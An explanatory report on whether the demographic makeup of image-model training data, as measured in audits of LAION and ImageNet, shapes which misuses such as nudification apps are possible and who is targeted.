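# How the demographic makeup of training data affects which misuses a generative model enables

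## The claim and what a reader needs to know first

Generative image models produce new pictures after training on large collections of existing ones. Developers take most of those pictures from the web, where some groups appear more often than others and in different settings. The demographic makeup of a collection is the number of people of each sex, age and racial or ethnic group it shows, along with the settings they appear in and the pictures' captions. Some people use the models to do harm, such as making fake nudes of a classmate or sexual images of children. A recurring claim in research on this abuse is that the makeup of the training data affects which harms a model makes possible and who suffers them.

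The clearest case is DeepNude, an app from June 2019 that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, a practice now called nudification. In Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, Samantha Cole described tests on more than a dozen photographs of women and men. The results for women ranged from passably realistic to badly distorted. When the reporters tried a photograph of a man, the app replaced his trousers with a vulva. The app's anonymous programmer told Motherboard that the software had learned from more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. He said it worked only on women because nude images of women were easier to find online, and that he hoped to make a male version.

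Three months later, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The State of Deepfakes*, a survey for the security company Deeptrace, that the algorithms could not do the same to men because their developers had trained them on images of women. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) present the claim as an early study's finding in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, which maps eleven categories of technology behind AI-made intimate images, starting with training data sets, and cites DeepNude as an illustration. But Deeptrace's case study reports no experiment, so the evidence consists of a newsroom's trials and a statement from the man who built the app.

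That is enough evidence that a program trained only on images of women's bodies will draw only women's bodies. It is weaker evidence of why the data included only women. The programmer also said that advertisements for X-ray glasses had inspired him and that he wanted to earn money from the idea, and someone selling an app for undressing women has little need for pictures of men. Scarcity may still have played a part. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) describes a set of 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt in which images of women outnumber images of men four to one. But these are artworks, and even at that ratio the set includes several hundred images of men.

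DeepNude was also a narrow program. It could only take in a photograph and return an altered one, and its maker chose the training pictures for that purpose. The models that matter most today learn from hundreds of millions of images that nobody picked one by one, and they can produce pictures of almost anything. Whether the lesson of DeepNude applies to them depends on how they learn.

### How a text-to-image model learns

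A text-to-image model produces an image from a written request, called a prompt. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the training. The weights start out as random numbers, so the output is meaningless at first. The developer then runs examples through the network, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times.

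For an image model each example is a picture with a caption. One much-used source is LAION, a family of public data sets that consist of links to web images and the text that accompanied them; Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, learned from it. The most common method is diffusion, which *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) sets out in a few steps:

1. Take a training image and add random noise to it, a little at a time, until only noise remains.
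2. Give the network a partly noised version along with the caption, and have it estimate the noise.
3. Compare the estimate with the noise that really went in, and adjust the weights.
4. Once training is over, start from pure noise and a user's prompt, and remove the estimated noise step by step until a picture emerges that fits the words.

*Precision or Recall?* (2024) writes the quantity that training tries to make small as

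L = E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(c)) ‖² ]

Here ε is the noise that was added, z_t is the noised image (in compressed form) at step t, c is the caption, τ_θ is the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The E stands for an average over the training examples, so the demographic makeup of those examples affects what the network learns. If one picture in a thousand shows a woman in a laboratory, roughly one in a thousand corrections to the network's weights comes from such pictures. This is a mechanical reason to expect a model to learn more about what its data show often. But the effect may be smaller than the raw counts suggest, because all examples adjust the same weights. The Copyright Office describes the aim of training as capturing patterns that extend to unseen situations, and what a network learns about light, skin and cloth from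 photographs of one group may help it draw another.

Captions are a second way that training data can affect how a model depicts different groups. DALL·E 2, an early model from OpenAI, and Stable Diffusion both process prompts with CLIP, a separate network that learned to match pictures with text. In each batch of picture-caption pairs, CLIP's training raises the similarity scores of the true pairs and lowers those of all the mismatched ones. A batch of 100 pairs gives 100 matches and 9,900 mismatches. If captions with a certain word mostly accompany pictures of one group, CLIP will tend to associate the word with that group before the image model has drawn anything. The person who posted a picture doesn't always write its caption. *Precision or Recall?* notes that the developers of several newer models put great weight on caption quality, and that the team behind DALL·E 3 studied machine-written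 captions. When a model is trained on such captions, the captioning software also affects how the data describe people.

Some image models predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. They depend on captioned examples in the same way diffusion models do.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and personalisation

After training, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and the pictures are no longer needed. Some developers keep the weights private. People can use these closed-weight models only through the developer's own service, which can refuse a prompt, screen the resulting image or close an account. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and alter them. Users can easily switch off any safety filters that come with the download, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

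DeepNude was an early example of this. Its maker withdrew it within days, but Ajder and colleagues found other people repackaging and distributing the software, and in July 2019 the original creators put it up for sale at $30,000 and found a buyer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, treats open-weight models as the case in which malicious users can get round filters and access rules. Closed weights don't guarantee protection either, since Ding and colleagues include proprietary models from Google, OpenAI and xAI among those that people can use to make intimate images without consent.

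Publishing the weights also lets people fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. The procedure is the one described above, but it needs far less data because it starts from weights that already work. An illustrator might fine-tune a model on their own drawings to get a consistent style. Ding and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned open-weight models into tens of thousands of variants for producing intimate images, mostly of women.

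Personalisation is fine-tuning on photographs of one person, so that the model can depict that person in new scenes. Diffusion models made this possible with a small set of photographs, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan. With many newer systems, a user only has to upload a single photograph and ask for a change. People on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok this way in December 2025 to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

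This complicates any argument based on the makeup of the training data. The victim of a personalised model need not appear in the original data, because the abuser supplies the face. The original data supplies the body, the pose and the surroundings, and a user can add to these by fine-tuning. So even if a developer leaves something out of the data, a determined user may still be able to generate it.

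### Default output, ability and use

Discussions of biased data often run together three things that can come apart.

A model's default output is what it produces when the prompt does not say who the people should be. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor without specifying the doctor's sex, the model chooses one. There is good evidence that training data shape such choices. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to assign a perceived gender and race or ethnicity to nearly 200 million people detected in that data set. They then counted how often women and men appear in images whose captions contain a given word (co-occurrence). A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They write that the connection had until then "largely remained an assumption rather than a measurement".

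A model's ability is what it can produce on request, how convincingly, and after how many attempts. DeepNude could not make a plausible nude of a man, even if a user wanted one. A model can have skewed defaults without having skewed abilities. It might draw a man nine times out of ten when asked for a doctor, but draw a woman just as well when the prompt asks for one. Ability matters more for misuse, because an abuser normally has a particular person or kind of person in mind and specifies this in the prompt.

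Misuse also depends on what people choose to do with a model. Ajder and colleagues looked at who appeared in deepfakes, which at the time were mostly videos with one person's face swapped for another's. On the five leading deepfake pornography sites, every subject was a woman. On 14 YouTube channels that carried non-pornographic deepfakes, 61% of the subjects were men. The survey did not trace which program made which video, so the two groups of videos may have come from different programs. Still, face-swapping evidently worked on men's faces, and the people who made pornography with it chose women.

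### The argument

Put in order, the claims that people make about data and abuse form a single argument with four premises:

1. **The data premise.** Groups of people differ in how often, and in what settings, they appear in training data.
2. **The ability premise.** These differences become differences in what a model can produce of each group.
3. **The harm premise.** Differences in ability decide who suffers harm, and of what kind.
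4. **The remedy premise.** Changing the data would therefore change the harm.

Each of them could turn out false, and it helps to fix beforehand what would show it.

The premise that training data represents demographic groups differently can be tested by counting. An audit would weaken the premise if it found women and men, or Black and White people, in similar numbers, in similar kinds of pictures and with similar captions. Differences that vanish or reverse from one large data set to the next would also weaken it. Auditors seldom know who the people in the pictures are and must label them by appearance, so a difference no larger than the labeling error is weak evidence.

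The ability premise would be weaker if a model depicted a rare group as convincingly, and in as few attempts, as a common one. A model might do this through composition, which means combining two things it learned separately into a kind of image absent from its training data. The premise would also be weaker, at least for open-weight models, if light fine-tuning closed the gap between groups.

Much of the support researchers offer here concerns the content of the images rather than the people in them. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of hateful material in image data, quotes an example from the developers of Parti, a Google text-to-image model. They had heavily filtered most of their data to remove sexual and other unsafe images, then added LAION-400M later in training. The model's pictures improved, but it also began to produce unsafe ones in some contexts. Bengio and colleagues likewise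 observe that people can misuse generators trained on nudity to make intimate deepfakes. The ability premise needs separate evidence because it implies that the sex, age or race of the people in the training images makes a difference, which neither statement implies.

The harm premise would gain support if the pattern of victims changed when a tool's abilities did, and it would fail if people with a tool that worked equally well on everyone kept choosing the same victims. Tools that work on only one sex are hard to interpret as evidence for or against the premise. Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos*, reported that many of the services then spreading worked only on women, although their developers could build on freely available diffusion models trained on far broader data than DeepNude. Either a shortage of suitable male images or the developers' judgment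 about what customers would pay for could explain that limit.

The remedy premise is the easiest to test by experiment, because a developer can change the data and train again. Concept filtering removes every training image that shows a chosen thing, such as nudity. Reweighting makes some images count for more, to restore proportions that filtering has disturbed. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering sexual content an increasingly effective way to make intimate deepfakes harder to produce, but they add that the relationship between data and abilities is "not yet fully understood". The premise would be in doubt if models kept the unwanted ability after such changes, if users could easily restore it, or if abusers switched to another model.

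A change in the data can also change the harm without reducing it. If DeepNude's maker had added 10,000 nude photographs of men, his data would have been balanced, but his app would have had twice as many potential victims. The remedy premise also does not strictly depend on the other three. Removing all nudity from the training data, whoever it shows, might prevent a good deal of abuse even if demographic makeup had no influence on who the victims are.

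## What audits have found about the people in training data

Training data can represent groups differently in at least four ways, and an audit that checks for one may miss the others.

The simplest demographic measure is a headcount of the people of each sex, age and racial or ethnic group in the images. Groups can also be pictured differently. If a data set had as many women as men, but half the women wore swimwear and nearly all the men wore suits, a model would still learn different things about each sex. Captions can differ too, so that one portrait is labeled "local teacher" and a very similar one "murder suspect". A data set may also hold thousands of photographs of some named individuals and none of others, which matters when an abuser targets a particular person.

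*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) offers a similar scheme for planning an audit. It goes beyond headcounts, which show only who is in the data, and also covers what else is in the data and how the people and the other content are associated.

### Counting the people in LAION-400M

The largest published count covers LAION-400M, a set of about 414 million captioned web images. The captions are alt text, the short descriptions web pages provide for people who cannot see the pictures. Earlier audits had mostly looked at samples or at the captions alone, but Girrbach and colleagues set out to label every visible person. They used a copy downloaded in September 2022, which still contained 90.7% of the original image-caption pairs.

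A detection program first drew a box around each person it found. When a human checked 200 images, 82.5% were fully correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. The team then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software and human labelers did not reliably agree on a person's sex. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million images.

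To label perceived gender, the team showed three million boxes to three vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They then trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, though they sometimes accepted agreement between two for boxes containing both men and women. The classifier sorts boxes into male, female, mixed and unclear. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, and on 95% and 90% of people in two other collections with human labels.

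Race and ethnicity were harder to label. The team searched for captions that contained a country name or a related word, took a million boxes for each of seven categories, and had the same three models label them. The team kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. In the Black category, 33.5% of the candidate boxes passed, compared with 2.7% in the Latino category. The resulting classifier scored 87.4% on its own test. But it was trained only on people whom all three models had matched to the caption's category, so it may well miss members of a group whose appearance those models don't associate with that group.

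Two people then labeled 648 images by hand. On gender, they and the classifier never disagreed about whether someone was a man or a woman, although they sometimes answered "unclear" or "mixed" where the classifier had picked a sex. On race and ethnicity there was much more disagreement. The usual measure here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases in which two labelers agree and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two people reached 0.654 with each other, and the classifier averaged 0.638 with them. If chance alone would produce agreement in one case out of five, a kappa of 0.65 means that the labelers agreed in about 72% of cases. So the classifier is nearly as good as a person at this task, but people are not very good at it.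 They most often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

About 42% of the boxes around people in LAION-400M show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the images with people in them show both, so a model trained on the dataset learns mostly from images that show men and women separately. White people are the largest racial group, with about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked more than half of all boxes as unclear on race or ethnicity, and White people make up more than half of the rest.

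The unclear boxes probably aren't a random selection. In testing, the classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than it did other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues think the true White share is even higher. They also found that its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, which may mean it misses Black people too.

The captions are also geographically skewed. About 600,000 images that show a person have captions naming the United States, and about as many have captions naming India, which has about four times the population. Captions mention China more often than any other country, but fewer than a quarter of the images with those captions show a person.

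### Do other data sets look the same?

Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifiers on CC12M, a web collection of 12 million captioned images, and found a similar makeup with a somewhat larger White share. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) studied the 2024 re-release of a much larger data set, from which LAION had removed links to suspected illegal images. They drew about a million links, retrieved 464,161 images and analysed 79,902 faces with FairFace and DeepFace. By both programs' estimates, White people made up 50–60% of the faces and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented.

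The FairFace program classified 57–61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. The team calculated a margin of error of about half a percentage point for its sample, so the choice of program affected the result far more than sampling error did. Counts of ImageNet, an older collection built to train image-recognition systems, differ by about as much. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) found 73,746 men and 26,840 women in it. A year earlier, Dulhanty and Wong had put women at almost 42% of the faces, according to Girrbach and colleagues' summary.

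| Data set | Who counted | What they counted | Men, as a share of people labeled male or female |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dulhanty and Wong | Faces | 58% |
| ImageNet | Prabhu and Birhane | Faces | 73% |
| LAION-400M | Girrbach and colleagues | Whole bodies | 55% |
| LAION-5B re-release | Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, with FairFace | Faces | 57–61% |
| LAION-5B re-release | Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, with DeepFace | Faces | over 70% |

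Men are the majority in every count, but the counts don't establish how large that majority is. The counts are also less independent than they look. LAION-400M and LAION-5B both come from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web, so counts of the two datasets were likely to be similar.

Age and sex are also linked. Both of Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' programs classified more people as young women and older men than chance would predict. The team measured the link with Ducher's Z, which is 0 when two traits occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. For women and the ages 20 to 29, it was 0.35. The excess shifted from women to men at age 30 in FairFace's results and 40 in DeepFace's, and FairFace's developers report that it picks the right age group only 60% of the time. Still, Prabhu and Birhane had seen the same pattern in ImageNet,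 where the average estimated age was 33 for men and just under 26 for women.

These figures support the premise about the data but complicate the argument that rests on it. Men outnumber women in the data, and White people outnumber every other racial group. If models were best at depicting the people who appeared most often in their training data, fake nudes of men would be easier to make than fake nudes of women. So if training data help explain why most victims are women, the reason must be something other than how many men and women the data contain.

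### What the captions associate with each group

Girrbach and colleagues looked for captions in LAION-400M that contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "suspect". They set aside images in which the people were mixed or unclear, and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its usual share:

Δ = (share among images with crime words − share in the whole data set) / share in the whole data set

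A Δ of 1, or +100%, means that the group's share doubles. The change was +206% for people labeled Middle Eastern and −22% for people labeled White. Suppose that Middle Eastern people appear in 4% of all images with a race label and White people in 60%. Their shares of the images with crime words would then be about 12% (4% × 3.06) and 47% (60% × 0.78). In this example the White share falls by 13 percentage points, while the Middle Eastern share rises by only eight. Whatever the baselines, an image of Middle Eastern people was about four times as likely (3.06 ÷ 0.78) as an image of White people to have a crime word in its caption.

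The share of men rose by 57% and the share of Black people by 51%. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people rose by between 13% and 20%, while the shares of East Asian and White people each fell by 22%.

These numbers need careful reading because a caption describes a whole picture, so a man who appears with the word "terrorist" may be a victim, a judge or an actor. The word list also includes "battery", which must match many captions about phones and cars. Random errors like these would tend to shrink the differences between groups, not create them. A systematic error would be more serious. The team noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when little of the person was visible. If the race classifier does the same, it could label someone Middle Eastern because of a headscarf or combat gear, and pictures of armed conflict would then inflate the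 association. This seems unlikely to account for a threefold difference, but the audit cannot rule out that it contributes.

The tone of the captions differs too. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a related pattern in faces. Their software labeled men's faces as angry, and women's as happy, more often than expected.

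To study settings, Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model write a paragraph about each person marked by a bounding box. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break text into recurring features, to find topics that were unusually common for each combination of sex and race. They scored each topic by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often a topic and a group occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. Firearms and military service scored high for Middle Eastern men, anime and dolls for East Asian women, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women. High-scoring topics for Black women included "volcanic eruption", which the team could not explain, and "curling", which may well refer to hair.

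This is good evidence that LAION-400M shows groups in different settings. A model trained on it has more examples of armed Middle Eastern men, relative to armed White women, than headcounts alone would suggest. That could matter to someone making racist propaganda. The evidence is of little use for understanding sexual abuse, for which the relevant settings are nudity and pornography.

### Sexual images and sexual words

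Work on that question began with ImageNet, which sorts pictures into classes by what they show. Prabhu and Birhane examined the version with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. They used a program to score the images for sexual content, then compared each class's average score with the estimated sex and age of the people shown. Young women dominated the classes with the highest scores. The top five were bikinis, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. The average estimated sex in these classes was between 0.16 and 0.19, on a scale where 0 is female and 1 is male, and the average estimated age was between 24 and 30.

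This happened in a data set where, according to the same paper, only about a quarter of the people were women. A group can therefore be a minority in a data set and still be overrepresented in certain settings. But the finding is partly a result of the method, because one of the program's categories was "sexy", which covers a lot of swimwear, and a class called "bikini" will contain mostly women in any collection. Five volunteers reviewed about 7,000 images from the suspect classes and all agreed on only 61 that were pornographic, voyeuristic or showed exposed private parts. Of these, 24 were in the bikini class, all taken of people on beaches without their consent.

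LAION-400M came out in 2021 with an online search tool, and users soon complained that harmless searches returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested this in *Multimodal datasets* and found that everyday words for mothers, aunts and grandmothers, and words such as "Indian" and "Nigerian", returned images from pornographic websites. The results included depictions of rape and doctored pictures of female celebrities.

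The search tool itself could have caused these results, since it ran on CLIP, which has its own biases. The authors therefore examined the captions directly. They selected every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina", and checked whether the caption or the web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". They found such a term for 34% of the 34,516 "Desi" images, 28% of the 37,769 "Latina" images and 16% of the 16,766 "Nun" images.

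These percentages are probably too high. Birhane and colleagues describe a simple string match and say that the task calls for more sophisticated methods. If the check also matched parts of words, "hot" would have flagged every web address containing "photo" or "hotel". Of the 11,782 "Desi" images that the word list flagged, LAION had labelled only 164 as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that LAION's labels are unreliable, but the word list may also flag too much, and very likely both are true. They didn't run the same check for "Latino" or any other word for men, so the test cannot show that women fare worse.

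Captions can also link a group's name with sexual content. Díaz and colleagues ran a topic classifier over the text in LAION-400M and found that words for queer identities often appeared with sexual topics. They warn that removing sexual content could eliminate nearly half of the images associated with some of these words. "Heterosexuality" also appeared with sexual topics, most often "LGBT Porn". One explanation is that few people mention sexual orientation in a caption unless the picture is about sex. Díaz and colleagues call the analysis a toy example, and it covers only the words, not the people in the pictures. A photograph of a lesbian couple at a supermarket is unlikely to have "lesbian" in its caption, so a search for the word would probably miss it.

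Girrbach and colleagues come closest to comparing women and men across a whole data set. They ran a hate-speech detector on the captions and calculated what share scored above a given threshold, as Birhane and other colleagues had done on samples in 2023. At every threshold, the rate was higher for images of women than for images of men. This can be consistent with the finding that women's captions are more positive, since most captions of women may be pleasant and a minority vile. Many of the high-scoring captions were pornographic, so for this report the detector is more useful as an accidental measure of sexual content than as a measure of hate. But it was trained on examples of hate against women and immigrants, so it was better suited to detecting abuse of women than abuse of men.

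### Named individuals

DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, is the largest public collection that auditors have examined. Its creators say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it in April 2025 to see what personal information it held.

Software used in one audit flagged a person's name in about 1.3 million of 12.8 million captions. The auditors found many errors when they inspected what the software had flagged as personal information, so the true number of captions with names is probably lower. If only a tenth of the flagged captions contained names, the same rate across the full collection would still give more than 100 million captions with names. Names in captions allow a model to connect a word with a face. This total does not show whether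 the named people are mostly women or men, or whether they are celebrities with thousands of pictures or private individuals with one.

By default, CommonPool's download program blurs every detected face to protect the people pictured. Users can turn the blurring off, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Blurring also doesn't hide a collection's demographic makeup. CommonPool's creators found that models trained on the blurred images could still classify race and gender far better than chance. They suggest that the models pick up cues from outside the face or from faces the detector missed.

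The evidence for this kind of skew is the weakest of the four. Girrbach and colleagues labeled 200 million people by sex and race, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues labeled about 80,000 by sex, race, age and facial expression. Neither group recorded who the people were.

### What the audits leave out

The labels in all of these audits reflect how people look, and the categories leave many people out. Girrbach and colleagues restricted gender to male and female because existing tools rarely recognise anyone as non-binary. Labelling by appearance is less of a problem for studying misuse than for some other purposes, since an image model also learns from appearances. But no one can use these counts to tell how well trans or non-binary people are represented.

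Some of the links in these datasets also stop working. Girrbach and colleagues could still download 90.7% of LAION-400M a year after its release, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues obtained usable images from only 46% of the links in their sample of the LAION-5B re-release. These losses can bias an audit if they aren't random. Websites close, and people ask for pictures of themselves to be taken down, perhaps most often when the pictures are intimate. A recent audit may therefore describe a different collection from the one Stable Diffusion was trained on in 2022.

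Developers rarely train on a whole data set. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed using parts of LAION-5B, and those parts could have a different demographic makeup from the rest. Hong and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose their training data, and that it is unclear whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool. Outsiders therefore cannot count the people in the training data of most closed-weight models.

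Some creators now audit their own data sets. *MICo-150K* (2025), a data set for teaching models to combine several pictures into one, includes an analysis of its 53,648 source images of faces. A vision-language model estimated each person's ethnicity, gender and age group, and the creators report a skew towards Western people and young adults. They argue that the age skew will do little harm because real users are also mostly young adults. The audit instructions for *MONET* (2026), a new text-to-image data set, tell a model to record the predominant gender and age in each image and the average skin tone, and to answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. This takes less work than labeling each person separately, but the model may record a picture of nine men and one woman only as masculine.

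None of the audits described here has counted the nude or sexual images of women and of men across a whole web-scale data set, which is the figure most needed for the argument about sexual abuse. Researchers could make this count with existing data and tools. Girrbach and colleagues have published their person boxes and share their gender labels with researchers on request, and nudity detectors have been available since before Prabhu and Birhane used one in 2020. Whoever does it would need to handle bare chests carefully, because they are ordinary in beach photographs of men and many detectors treat them differently in women. Until someone makes the count, no one can say whether sexual images of women in these collections outnumber those of men by two to one or by twenty to one, or how many of either a model needs.

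## How the makeup of the data becomes an ability of the model

A skewed data set affects misuse only if it gives the model skewed abilities. Much of the research on this link has measured whether a model's default output has the same skew as its training images, which is easier to measure than ability. Evidence on ability comes mostly from separate work on how many images of a subject a model must be trained on before it can generate that subject.

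### Why models copy proportions

Training fits a diffusion model to the distribution of its data, so a bias in the data should reappear in the output, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, point out. The reason lies in the training rule, which penalises the squared difference between the noise that went into an image and the network's estimate of it. A noisy image could have come from many different originals. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is:

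ε*(z_t, t, c) = E[ ε | z_t, t, c ]

Kinds of picture that are common for the caption c therefore pull the estimate harder. If 90% of the pictures with "engineer" in their captions show men, most starting patches of noise will drift towards a man. A network that learned these means perfectly would draw women at the rate

P(woman | "engineer") = N(woman, "engineer") / N("engineer")

where N counts training images. This fraction sets the default output. It does not set what happens when a user asks for a female engineer, because that request draws on a different group of training images.

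Suppose a million captions contain "engineer" and 10% of the images show women, while 100 captions contain "glassblower" and half of the images show women. When a prompt doesn't specify gender, the model will draw a man nine times out of ten for "engineer" and a woman half the time for "glassblower". But it will probably draw female engineers better than female glassblowers, despite their lower proportion, because it has learned from 100,000 pictures of female engineers and only 50 of female glassblowers.

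### How well the data predict default output

Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely default output follows the data. They collected 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the LAION-400M captions that contained it and whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then generated 100 pictures per word with each of two models, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, using a prompt that didn't specify sex, and calculated the same share for these 742,000 pictures. They used only pictures of one person whose sex the labeling software could clearly identify, and they left out words with fewer than 100 captions.

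A straight line through the results had an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. R² compares the errors of the line with those of a much cruder guess:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

An R² of 0.64 means that the line's squared error is 36% of the squared error from guessing the average share of women for every word. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so the typical error is 40% smaller. If guessing the average were typically off by 30 percentage points, the line would typically be off by 18.

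The team measured whether CLIP, the network that links text with pictures, placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men. R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two outside collections.

These relationships are strong, but R² measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep it is, so a model that doubled every deviation in its data could still have an R² of 1. Also, no one retrained the models on different data to see whether the skew would change. The data very plausibly caused most of the skew, since an image model learns what sailors look like from its training images. But Stable Diffusion also inherits associations from its text encoder, and OpenAI has not published the data it used to train that encoder. LAION-400M is also a stand-in for the actual training data, because these versions of Stable Diffusion were trained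 on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

Using curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining variation comes from indirect links, in which a word becomes skewed through other words that often appear beside it.

The team could not establish a similar relationship for race because too few images paired the words with people who were not White. This is a serious gap for arguments about racist misuse. A model's defaults could matter a good deal to someone who asks for pictures of criminals without specifying their race, but this regression does not show how far the data determine those defaults.

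For most sexual abuse the regression has little bearing, because abusers usually specify whom they want to see.

### Do models exaggerate the skew?

Several researchers have reported bias amplification, in which an image model is more biased than its training data. If so, even a small imbalance in a data set might produce a large one in the output. Some of these researchers compared a model's output with employment statistics. Roos and colleagues note that this comparison cannot show whether the model amplified a bias or only copied it, because the training data may already be more skewed than the workforce.

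Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with the training data. They chose 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion draw 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four short prompts. Amplification for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women make up 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, then A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

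On average, the model seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points. But the training captions were very different from the test prompts. The prompts never mentioned sex, while 59.5% of the captions did, and captions mentioned it more often when the person's sex was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated their sex, compared with 30% for men. Counting all the captions therefore includes many women whom the short prompt "mechanic" would not produce. Captions were also more detailed, and "president" in a caption often meant the president of a company or club, while the same word in a prompt produced images of a head of state.

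The team then repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and the gap shrank each time.

| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Short, without sex | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state sex | Short, without sex | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Short, without sex | 6.76 |
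| Most similar, and without sex | Short, without sex | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

When the model received the training captions word for word, it reproduced the proportions in its data almost exactly. So most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. Because of this mismatch, a developer who counts the women in all training pictures of mechanics will overestimate how many women the model will draw by default. The output is still just as skewed for the many people who type short prompts.

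The same experiment also provides rare evidence about the model's ability. When a caption stated the person's sex, the sex of the person in the generated picture matched that of the person in the training picture 98.41% of the time. So a model that draws few female mechanics by default can draw one when asked. The test checked only whether the person looked male or female, and did not measure how realistic the picture was or how many attempts a difficult scene would take.

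Default output also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the data. Many image generators use guidance, a technique in which the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger guidance weight w makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Roos and colleagues trained small models on images of digits in which most examples of each digit had the same background colour. At low guidance and with few denoising steps, the models used the usual colour less often than it appeared in the training data. At high guidance, they used it more often. The team also had Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw portraits of lawyers, keeping the model's weights fixed and changing only the number of denoising steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9%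 to 98.7%, so the share of women varied almost fourfold.

### How many pictures it takes to learn a face

The clearest attempt to connect the number of training images with an ability concerns named people. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images of a person, or of an art style, from which a model can produce recognisable imitations:

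threshold = min { k : the person is recognisable in pictures from a model trained on k images of them }

The direct way to find how many pictures of someone a model needs before it can draw that person would be to remove all of the person's pictures from the training data, put back k of them, train a model from scratch and test whether it can draw the person. With 100,000 available pictures, a search that halves the range of k each time would require training about 17 models. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost $10 million for a single person.

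The researchers instead used existing models and compared people who already differed in how often they appeared in the training data. They selected 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and searched the captions in Stable Diffusion's training data for their names. On average, only 60% of images with a matching caption showed the person or art style in question, so the researchers used face recognition to check the pictures against reference photographs. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured how similar the faces were to the real ones. They ordered the people by image count, used a standard algorithm to find where the average similarity shifted, and took the first shift as the threshold.

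For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and a larger training set, the thresholds were 527 and 369. Verma and colleagues suggest that politicians need fewer images because more of their pictures show them alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities.

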